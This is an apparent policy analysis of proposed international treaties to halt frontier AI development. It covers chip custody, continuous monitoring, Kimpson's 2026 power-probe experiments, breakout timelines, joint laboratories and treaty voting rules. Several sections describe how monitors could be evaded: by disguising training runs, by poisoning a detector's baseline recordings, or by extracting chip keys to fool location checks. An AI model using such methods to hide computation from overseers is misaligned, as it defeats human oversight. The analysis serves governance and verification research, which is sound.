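A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources is much closer to the 1946 plan. The organization would gather most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities, starting with the large training centers that already exist. It would develop and run the most advanced models there, and states would use them for approved purposes. A state that misused the models could lose access first to the best ones and eventually to the chips. Member states could also vote to activate remote off-switches, perhaps with only 30% in favor.

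The proposal mainly concerns control of the chips, regardless of who owns them. In the table's terms, it combines custody with international operation. Under the 2025 drafts, by contrast, the technical staff would monitor the machines while companies continued to run them.

The model for the organization's early decision-making is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries set up in 1952. Its executive, the High Authority, could fine companies and, in a crisis, set production quotas. But the founding treaty did not change who owned the mines and steelworks. The High Authority did not run them either, whereas the chip organization would take over far more of the daily work.

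### Would an international owner see violations more clearly?

Under the 2025 drafts, the mere existence of an undeclared cluster would be an obvious violation, as a mine outside the international authority's control would have been under the 1946 plan. Violations inside a declared site can be much harder to spot, because the same chips can do lawful or forbidden work.

Ownership alone would not solve this problem. Amazon and Microsoft own the chips they rent out but do not see everything their customers do with them. An international body that owned chips and rented them out would be in much the same position.

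An agency that held the chips could see violations clearly only if it also ran them and sold finished services, such as answers from approved models, instead of renting the chips out. Its staff would then start every large job, so any large job started by someone else would be a violation. But a university that wanted to run its own program on more than 16 chips would have to persuade the staff to run it. The Atomic Development Authority would have had a simpler task, because its plants would have made a few standard products, while a large data center may run thousands of different programs for its customers.

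### Inspectors from rival countries

The November draft would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve the larger permitted training runs, which would expose data centers to the rivalry that worried the consultants of 1946. Inspectors from either country could delay the other's models, such as one for drug discovery, to help their own country's companies. International staff would have less reason to do this, though they could still favor their home countries.

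Private ownership might make secret violations harder to organize. A government that wanted to hide a project in a company's data center would need the company's help, and some of the company's employees might report the project. But governments benefit when their AI companies succeed, so domestic officials may be reluctant to enforce the rules against them. The companies would have less reason to race, because none could get ahead by training a larger model.

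Countries could still compete for chips, because neither 2025 draft limits how many a country may hold in declared sites. The more chips a country held, the less time it would need for a breakout. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar weakness, since a member may lawfully build more enrichment capacity than its power stations need. Even if the Executive Council capped the world's chip production, the United States and China would still have to agree on who got the chips.

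### If the host country seizes a site

An international site would have to be in some country, whose government could send soldiers to seize it. Other countries would have much less warning than the 12 months Baruch expected after the seizure of an atomic plant. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the largest training runs of 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about two months. The largest existing data center, with more than a million, could do it in about five days. These times cover only the computing. The government would also need code, data and skilled people, all of which the United States and China have.

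International custody would add little warning of such a seizure. It would make the seizure obvious, but so would foreign inspectors at a private site, since the government would have to expel or deceive them. Custody would help more if the guards had time to disable the chips before losing control of the building.

The planners of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants evenly among countries. Doing the same with chip sites would require moving many chips. If the United States held 72% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents and China held 10%, giving them equal shares would mean moving about 6 million to China. The United States would be unlikely to agree, since it restricts even the sale of such chips to China.

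Spreading the chips would also do little to prevent what worries pause advocates, an ASI that nobody can control. Two countries with similar numbers of bombs may deter each other from using them, but a country's own chips would not protect it from an uncontrollable ASI built in a data center that a rival had seized. The country might even use its chips to try to build ASI first. Pause advocates therefore care more about whether other countries can disable a seized site than whether they have a similar one.

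Scher and colleagues suggest three ways to make a seized or withdrawn site less useful, although their draft does not require any of them.

- American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips. A government planning a seizure would try to cut off or block the signal first.
- New chips could contain locks that required several countries to keep renewing a license. Cutting the connection would not help the government, because the chips would stop when their licenses ran out. But a political quarrel or a technical fault could also shut down chips that hospitals and banks were using.
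- The United States and China could place important sites in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if either withdrew. The host might be tempted to seize it, and both powers could put pressure on the host. A small country without an AI industry would have less use for the chips.

A switch or license could make stolen chips useless, whereas nothing similar could disable stolen plutonium. This is the best reason to think that a chip treaty could rely less on physical custody than atomic control did. But existing chips lack strong enough locks, and a government that seized hundreds of thousands of chips would have the time and money to try to break the locks.

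### The costs of international ownership

Buying the world's AI chips for international ownership would cost around $600 billion, based on the stock in May 2026 and the mid-2025 price of $30,000 per H100. This doesn't include the buildings and power supplies. The price might be lower, because newer chips provide more computing power for the money and older ones have lost value. In 1946, by contrast, the large plants that made bomb material had no private shareholders for an international authority to buy out.

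An agency that owned and ran most of the world's AI chips would have great power over everyone who depended on them. It could refuse service to a country or company, and its leaders could use the models for their own purposes. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse even their milder plan, since it centralizes AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They reply that on the present path, one to ten people might control an ASI. That is a reason to prevent ASI, but not a reason to choose international ownership if safeguards can also prevent ASI.

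Companies would also worry about their secrets, because an operator has more opportunity than a visiting inspector to copy a model or look at customers' data. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry feared losing trade secrets even to inspectors, and lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters.

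Ordinary users might get worse service too. A customer who dislikes one cloud company can switch to another, but an agency with a monopoly would have to decide how much computing each country received. The proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources suggests quotas that better reflect population and need. Quotas based on population alone would give the United States about 4% of the world's AI computing power. Congress would be very unlikely to accept that, since data centers in the United States hold most of that power today.

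During a halt to AI development, the agency might also struggle to recruit the good engineers that the 1946 consultants expected an operator to attract. Its staff would mostly keep old models running on chips they were not allowed to improve, and many of the best engineers might prefer other work.

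## Checking what the chips are used for

If companies keep their chips, as the November draft would allow, inspectors have to find out what the chips are being used for. Article VII would require continuous monitoring at every declared site. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and controls inside the chips. Operators would also declare what they run, and the technical staff could rerun some of that work to see whether the results match.

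Nuclear inspectors already use some of this equipment. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. But seals are less informative in a data center. An intact seal on a container of plutonium shows that nobody has taken any out, whereas one on a rack of chips shows only that the rack is still there, not what the chips have been used to train.

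### Getting permission to train

Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the country would send the technical staff a report with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The staff would examine the data under supervision, at the site or through an approved secure system, and a log would record what they opened. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. If the country withheld too much, the staff could refuse the run.

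American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the code used only techniques on the approved list. Either side could refuse or demand changes, and training could start only after both had agreed in writing. Developers often adjust a run partway through, so the staff would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the country would report any that the developer made.

The staff could ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. If they saw worrying abilities or behavior, they could order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until they thought it safe to continue.

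Inspectors would probably find it easier to judge the code than the checkpoints. A program either uses an unapproved technique or it doesn't, but tests of a model's abilities are often ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in a test's wording can alter the result, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. They also cite an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't prove a model is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. If the staff stopped a country's training run, the country could therefore often dispute the evidence.

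The approved list also covers only training, so no one would need the inspectors' approval to prompt a finished model in a better way or to let it work longer on each question.

### Telling training from inference

All these checks assume that the developer asks for permission. To catch one who doesn't, inspectors have to recognize training from its physical effects.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results and then start the next step. Their power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, roughly once a second. Chips that serve users handle requests that arrive at irregular times, so their power use has no such regular pattern. Training also requires chips to exchange much more data than serving users does.

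The simplest control uses this last difference. If slow cables connect the chips, a site can run existing models but cannot train a large one efficiently, and an inspector can check the cables by sight. Scher and colleagues warn that this holds for the algorithms of 2025. Slow cables will become a weaker barrier as researchers find ways to train with less communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), MIRI's catalogue of methods, describes the more ambitious idea of modifying existing chips through software updates, better security and operating licenses so that they are useful only for inference.

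Most of the other methods are still at the research stage:

| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear plants | Who came in and whether anyone moved the chips | Reveals little about the computation |
| Review of code and data | Possible now | What the operator intends to run | The operator may run something else |
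| Slow cables between chips | Possible now | That large-scale training would be inefficient | Weaker as training needs less communication |
| Electrical probe on each chip | Prototype | Whether the chip is doing undeclared work | Depends on honest sample recordings |
| Power meter for a whole site | Computer simulation | Whether a large training run is under way | May miss smaller runs |
| Records of network traffic | Early research | What entered and left the cluster | Does not show whether the work was lawful |
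| Rerunning declared work | Proposal | Whether the declaration was true | Inspectors need the code, the data and chips of their own |
| Secure controls inside chips | Proposal, though current chips have some of the parts | What the chip did, and possibly a way to stop it | Owners may be able to break them |

### What the experiments of 2026 found

The most encouraging result comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded its electric current for 23.4 hours. He then gave a detection program examples of only the declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and idling). The program raised an alarm when the current differed from these examples, so the method works without anyone knowing in advance how a cheat would disguise training.

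Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, such as running it beside inference on the same chip or making its timing irregular. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. In a continuous test that alternated short bursts of training with ordinary inference, the program caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training and were easier to fool. As Kimpson reports, Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with a similar probe, while Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from the chips' own sensors. Against the hardest disguises they had not seen before, the detectors' success rate fell to between 43% and 88%. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it back to at least 98% by adding a second test.

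Kimpson's method has a different weakness, because an operator could tamper with the sample recordings. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording "normal" work, the program may learn to treat training as normal. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings completely hid one of the disguised runs. The program raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors, and it still recognized undisguised training, so it would have seemed to work in a simple check.

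Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise until the alarm stops. False alarms would be a problem at a large site. His monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, so 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 11,000 an hour at the same rate. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

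A meter on the power supply of a whole site would be much cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training. When the operator made no effort to hide, they detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises defeated the method, and it required the operator to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. Even then, the meter caught at least 87% of these disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to get an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

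These figures come from simulated power data, and the method looks for one dominant training run. The simulated data center treats four small training runs as normal background, each drawing a little over 1% of the AI chips' power. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that share would be about 1,250 chips, which could reach the 10²⁴ limit in nine days, so inspectors would also need meters on smaller groups of chips. They would have to rule out other work whose power use rises and falls at a similar rate, too.

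Network records could help inspectors check what the operator declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world, without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. It leaves open how inspectors would decide whether the declared work was lawful.

### Why inspectors need to be there

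MIRI wants inspectors at the sites because nobody can yet rely on monitoring that runs on the chips. A chip's owner could exploit its security flaws or skip the software update that contains the monitoring.

Even confirming a chip's location from a distance is difficult. In one method, a server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, and the chip identifies itself with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key and put it in a decoy while the real chip went elsewhere. It proposes identifying chips by features of their hardware instead.

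Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems, but somebody has to install and guard them. Kimpson's results depend on the assumptions that the operator cannot touch the probe and that inspectors can use the operator's chips to make their recordings.

Some governments would not want foreign inspectors in military or intelligence data centers. Article VII would allow more automated equipment and fewer visits at sensitive sites, but these may also be the easiest places for a government to hide a training run. Scher and colleagues admit that countries might see the unequal treatment as unfair. Some of these sites may do no AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that their operators could move the non-AI work to ordinary processors or let inspectors analyze the code.

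If the technical staff could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the site would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

### Controls inside the chips

Secure chips could eventually replace much of this inspection. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in a 2024 report that they would take two to five years to develop. They assumed that governments may secretly try to defeat the controls but would face serious consequences if other countries caught them. Less secure versions might take only months.

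When Scher and colleagues used this estimate in November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the earlier report, so they counted the full time from then. Governments would then have to get the controls into enough chips. Scher and colleagues think this might take one to two years by retrofitting existing chips, if governments were already tracking them, or about four years by waiting for new chips. On these figures, the earliest that secure chips could be in wide use is the end of 2028, and it might take until 2034.

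According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 chip already counts its own operations and measures its network traffic and power use. Designers could add a limit set by a license. A more ambitious design would put a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to check every instruction and data transfer. But the 2026 experiments made more progress with sensors outside the chip than with secure controls inside it.

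Experts disagree about whether such controls can work between rival governments. The most optimistic estimate in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic is "total impossibility". The board also describes a middle option of adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing hardware. These devices could send readings to inspectors elsewhere, but could not show what the chips were calculating.

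### How fast a site could break out

Even an excellent monitor has very little time to work with. Suppose a government decides to use a declared site with 100,000 H100s for forbidden training. At the effective speed assumed earlier, 990 trillion operations per second for each chip, the site performs:

100,000 × 990 trillion = 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

It would pass the training limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 10,100 seconds, or 2.8 hours

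A run as large as the biggest of 2025 would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.05 million seconds, or 58 days

The IAEA's shortest standard target for detecting missing material, about a month, would be far too slow for chips. Between two monthly visits, this site could complete more than 250 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Late detection is also less useful for AI than for nuclear material, because the finished model may already exist in many copies.

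Continuous monitoring could be fast enough to detect the violation. Kimpson's monitor typically took 3 seconds, in which time the site would complete only 0.03% of the computing needed to reach the limit. The site-wide power meter could take too long to catch a well-disguised run at 10²⁴ FLOP, but there would be weeks to catch a frontier-sized one. If the efficiency losses in the small experiments also applied at that scale, disguising the run would lengthen it from 58 days to between 113 and 215.

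Stopping the run is harder than detecting it. If a company is cheating on its own, the inspectors can alert the host government, which can cut the power. If the government is responsible, it can ignore a shutdown order and expel the inspectors. The November draft mentions a remote switch that the Executive Council would control, but it would need secure chips that do not exist yet. A switch on the building's power supply would be simpler to install, but the government could send soldiers to turn the power back on.

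Without a reliable switch, inspectors could not stop a determined government from passing the 10²⁴ limit. They could still give other countries several weeks' warning to act before the site matched the largest runs of 2025. The warning would be useful only if a dangerous model needed that much training, and it would be much shorter at the largest sites. It would also shrink as methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a result that takes 58 days now would take about 19 days after one year and about 6 after two.

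This is the main argument for destroying the chips, the option that Scher and colleagues rejected. They reply that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty should be enough to stop a violator. Their reply depends heavily on political will, because governments might have only weeks to agree on a response if the chips were monitored, but could take years if the chips had been destroyed. Switching off the chips that inspectors can't monitor would not help much, since a government could soon switch them on again.

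### When inference helps to build the next model

The drafts leave inference largely unrestricted, on the assumption that running today's models does little to bring ASI closer. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of ASI. They expected this to change once a model could automate much of AI research.

Newer evidence weakens that assumption. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious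 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply well to messier research.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its coding agents were speeding up the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

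A treaty would remove some of this help, because AI researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic's agents work in a company that can run large experiments, but under the November draft, any experiment above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Smaller experiments would not, and an AI could plan and analyze a great many of them.

Faster research would also weaken the treaty's limits sooner. If the pace of efficiency gains also doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. The unmonitored cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below two after one year instead of two years. METR measured performance on tasks, not training efficiency, so this only illustrates how sensitive the limits are to faster research.

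The sensors described above would not detect this research. A model looking for a better training method and a model helping a student with homework are both doing inference, and power meters may not be able to distinguish them. Inspectors would have to see what users asked and what the model answered. AI companies already look for some dangerous requests, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough this monitoring is. Customers would have much more reason to object if inspectors from a rival country could read their code and business plans.

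METR's work at Anthropic shows how difficult such an investigation could be, even with the company's cooperation. A small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. The published version omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Treaty inspectors would have stronger rights to see code and data, and companies would have less to fear from competitors if nobody could train a larger model, but the evidence could still be hard to interpret.

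Governments would also struggle to agree on when a model had become too good at research. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

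Governments could respond by banning any use of the models that are best at AI research, including inference. This would take away useful products, and it would work only for models that companies had not released openly. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on a cluster too small to need a declaration. The longer governments wait to sign a treaty, the more capable these models will be.

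The November draft's safety rule could cause another problem. It requires a site to switch off its chips whenever the technical staff cannot tell whether the chips are being used for prohibited activities, which include some AI research. If inspectors could not distinguish that research from ordinary inference, the rule, read strictly, would shut down many services the drafters want to preserve.

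## Deciding whether a joint laboratory may go further

Several proposals would exempt one international laboratory from the limits described so far, allowing it to train models that would be illegal everywhere else. This part of the chip treaties most closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which alone would have been allowed to make bomb material or research atomic explosives.

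### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) described such a laboratory in detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as humans at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the 2025 drafts. Member governments would require cloud companies to block larger runs by anyone else.

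Hausenloy and colleagues think it is too late to audit a model once it exists, because its abilities may grow quickly during training. They want constant, centralized oversight by people who can stop a run at the first sign of danger.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The plan sets no FLOP limit for the laboratory itself and relies on proof of safety at each step. But *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion policy paper, concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety." If MAGIC followed this rule strictly, it might not get beyond its starting point for many years.

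The laboratory would have its own specialized hardware, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Companies could keep their chips and use them below the limit. MAGIC would monopolize the dangerous activity without owning most of the world's chips. The planners of 1946, by contrast, wanted an international authority to own the mines and plants as well.

Member countries would share the results after the laboratory had checked that they were safe to release. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific discoveries from specialized systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would divide the profits fairly. Any country could join the moratorium, but few would see the research itself. Only selected scientists could work on the most advanced models, and even researchers from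 member countries would have to wait for the laboratory to vet its findings.

This secrecy would be hard to maintain. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed up to 130,000 people, as evidence that secrets can be kept. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviets still needed four years to build one, whereas someone who stole a finished AI model could run it the same day.

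In Miotti's version, MAGIC would also set the limit for everyone else and lower it as methods improved, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have kept revising its list of dangerous activities. An organization that does the research is well placed to know where the limit should be, but MAGIC would enlarge its own monopoly each time it lowered the limit.

### Other versions of the exception

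Miotti's treaty, published soon afterwards, is much vaguer. Under Article VI, governments would promise only to negotiate over the agency that would verify compliance and study powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and ASI. Article VII adds a general promise to share the benefits worldwide.

The treaty neither specifies whose chips the agency would use nor exempts the agency from the ban. Read strictly, the ban would stop a member from hosting an agency that trained a model above the limit. The agency would then have to find its compelling evidence in smaller models, unless governments agreed on an exemption in the later negotiations.

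Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation gives its joint laboratory a fixed limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth the size of the largest runs of 2025. Bilge compared the laboratory to CERN, the European particle physics center, where countries pool money and expertise. He also wanted countries to have online access to safe models, so they would have less reason to race.

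Bilge and Miotti later worked together on *A Narrow Path*, which proposes an international laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). GUARD would also pool countries' resources, and the plan would ban its competitors. During the plan's 20-year ban on artificial superintelligence, GUARD could work only on weaker systems.

One reader suggested that the industry might accept GUARD more readily if GUARD could sell shares and offer subscriptions to its models. But the prospect of income would give the laboratory a commercial reason to hurry, and avoiding such pressure is one of the main arguments for a monopoly.

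The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), also proposes two limits. A joint laboratory could develop AI that posed very high risks, but nobody could develop AI that posed extreme risks until adequate safety measures existed.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024, openly presents itself as an heir to the 1946 plan. Its ten member organizations include PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which dates from 1947. Guerreschi wants a treaty that would reliably prevent ASI and serious misuse of AI, and make power and wealth less concentrated. He lists several prominent people outside the coalition who have suggested the Baruch Plan as a model, including Anthropic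 co-founder Jack Clark and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who called it "an important avenue to explore".

The coalition borrows Baruch's diplomatic approach, in which the country with the most advanced technology proposes to put it under international control. Guerreschi, however, wants the United States to make the proposal jointly with China. The coalition also borrows the idea of a single international developer. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal on Guerreschi's website, describes the 1946 plan as the most appropriate inspiration for a joint laboratory, ahead of CERN and the International Space Station.

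The coalition describes the Baruch Plan as more sweeping than it was. According to *Harnessing AI Risk*, an earlier text on the same website, all members of the United Nations would have handed their nuclear arsenals to one agency with exclusive rights over atomic research and energy. But only the United States had an arsenal then, and Baruch would have let countries and companies do much atomic work under license. An AI treaty modeled closely on his plan would leave most AI development outside the laboratory, as MAGIC would.

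### Would an international laboratory be any safer?

Pause advocates who favor a joint laboratory argue that somebody has to learn how to control powerful AI. Without a laboratory, a halt might stop progress on control as well as on the models themselves. Companies that want to slow down fear that their competitors will overtake them, but a laboratory with a legal monopoly could stop for a year without that risk.

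They also think it would help persuade countries to join. Countries without an AI industry have little say over a technology that may transform their economies, and MAGIC would give them a voice and a share of the benefits. Miotti would offer members technical expertise and restrict exports of advanced hardware to non-members. The offer would be less attractive to the United States and China, which already have leading AI companies and would have to share results with their main rival. Each would mainly gain assurance that the other was not secretly ahead.

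Opponents reply that an AI nobody can control is just as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company. Scher and colleagues list a joint project among the alternatives to the halt they propose, but reject it because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and they think an ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. The analogy with 1946 is weak here because plutonium in a vault does nothing by itself, so it mattered most who controlled it, while pause advocates fear a system that could also act against its owners.

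One critic of the exemption argued that if the limit is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and that if crossing it might be catastrophic, the laboratory shouldn't cross it either. The critic also thought people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that banned something as too dangerous to build and then let a favored group build it.

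Supporters of a laboratory can answer that the danger depends partly on who does the work. Competition, theft and misuse all add to the danger, and a well-guarded monopoly would reduce them. Some models might be too risky for a hundred competing companies to build but acceptable for one cautious laboratory. Bilge's ceiling is an attempt to keep the laboratory to models it could build at acceptable risk, but nobody knows how many FLOP that would allow.

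A laboratory could also make the rest of the treaty harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that its safety research might be dangerous. For example, to reduce how much people must trust blindly, the laboratory might find a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller opaque model. If the method leaked, a company could use it to make the largest existing models far more capable. The laboratory would also bring together the chips, code and experts that a host government would need for a breakout. And its staff would help decide whether their next model was safe, although they would naturally want to build it.

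The objections are strong against a laboratory that may build ASI whenever its own experts are satisfied. A fixed ceiling like Bilge's would weaken them, but it would also make the laboratory less useful. Both 2025 drafts leave existing models in use, so safety researchers could study them without an exemption. These models are much more capable than the GPT-4-level systems MAGIC would have started with, which makes useful safety research easier during a halt. A laboratory would be worth the added risk only if the important problems appeared solely in models stronger than today's. Many pause advocates expect some problems to appear only in such models, but these are also the models they least want anyone to build.

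### When the halt could end

The 2025 drafts create no joint laboratory. Article III of If Anyone Builds It's September draft would let members make voluntary contributions to the new agency for safety research, including work on alignment and on how models reach their answers. The preamble on the If Anyone Builds It website calls for preventing ASI "under present conditions", which leaves open building it later.

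In the November draft, an international project might come at the end of the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning ASI work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- there is a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

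Governments might also require solutions to unemployment, concentration of power and other problems. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, including who would own the project. A "monitored" project could be an international laboratory like MAGIC, or a national or private one with foreign inspectors.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a halt should end. None of the treaties it surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. A treaty with no exit terms would normally last until every member agreed to end it, so one country could keep it in force even after the danger had passed.

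Finke rated possible conditions on how well they capture the real risk, how easily governments could verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Condition for easing the limits | Captures the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
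| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A global project scores only medium on risk because it doesn't make AI safe by itself. It would give researchers time and resources, but they would still have to decide when to continue. Finke also thinks few governments would want to create an organization that might become more powerful than they are.

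Progress in safety captures the risk best, but it is hard to define. One possible test is whether people can trick a model into producing harmful output. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the public could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had lifted the halt after the first result would have acted too soon. Other possible tests are a mathematical proof that a model meets safety requirements, or a complete explanation of its outputs in terms that people understand. Finke doesn't recommend any particular test and thinks none would be enough alone.

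Such tests are the best argument for a laboratory. Some of the conditions Finke discusses would require a safe model above a certain level of ability. If the treaty's limits ruled out models that capable, nobody could lawfully build the one needed to prove the halt unnecessary. Governments would have to exempt someone, or accept evidence from weaker models and hope that it held for stronger ones.

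Finke recommends postponing this decision. The limits would take effect immediately and last five years, while a new organization worked out the conditions for easing them. If members couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

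The two plans also give different countries the power to obstruct. Finke's agreement seems to lapse unless its members agree to extend it, so a government eager to resume training could refuse. If the halt could end only after a global project existed, a country whose participation was essential could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

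## Designing the governing body and its voting rules

The power to obstruct also depends on who votes in the treaty's institutions. The two 2025 drafts set nearly the same training limits but have very different governing bodies. A council of 15 countries would decide most questions by majority under the September draft, while the November draft would have the United States and China decide jointly, each with a veto.

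### A council of fifteen

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Article III, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every party one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. The conference would set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect most of an Executive Council. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, would do the daily work.

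Five of the council's 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms, spread across the world's regions. No country would have a veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, with at least ten members present. The five permanent members therefore could not block a vote by staying away unless a sixth member joined them. Appointing a Director-General would take two thirds of the votes, so the ten elected members could do it even if all five permanent members objected.

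*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, reserves seats for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States because they were the recognized nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argues that the earlier treaty would have foundered without them. The history doesn't support this very well, since China and France joined that treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

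The five seats don't match the AI industry either. Britain, France and Russia would always be on the council, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are essential to the chip industry, would have to win elections. The IAEA has a more suitable rule. Its outgoing board designates 13 of the 35 members of the next one, mainly because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology. A chip treaty could reserve seats in the same way for the countries most advanced in AI and chipmaking.

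### Why the council shrank to two

The September drafters had already considered starting with only the United States and China. They warned that a central agency requires more trust, and that governments might doubt its independence from its most powerful members. In a two-country agreement, each country would give up less autonomy. The drafters chose the larger body to show what controls could look like if leaders around the world recognized the danger.

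Two months later a smaller body had replaced it. Scher and colleagues write that this smaller body reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities", because no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. They also expect the agreement to adapt faster if fewer countries have to approve each change.

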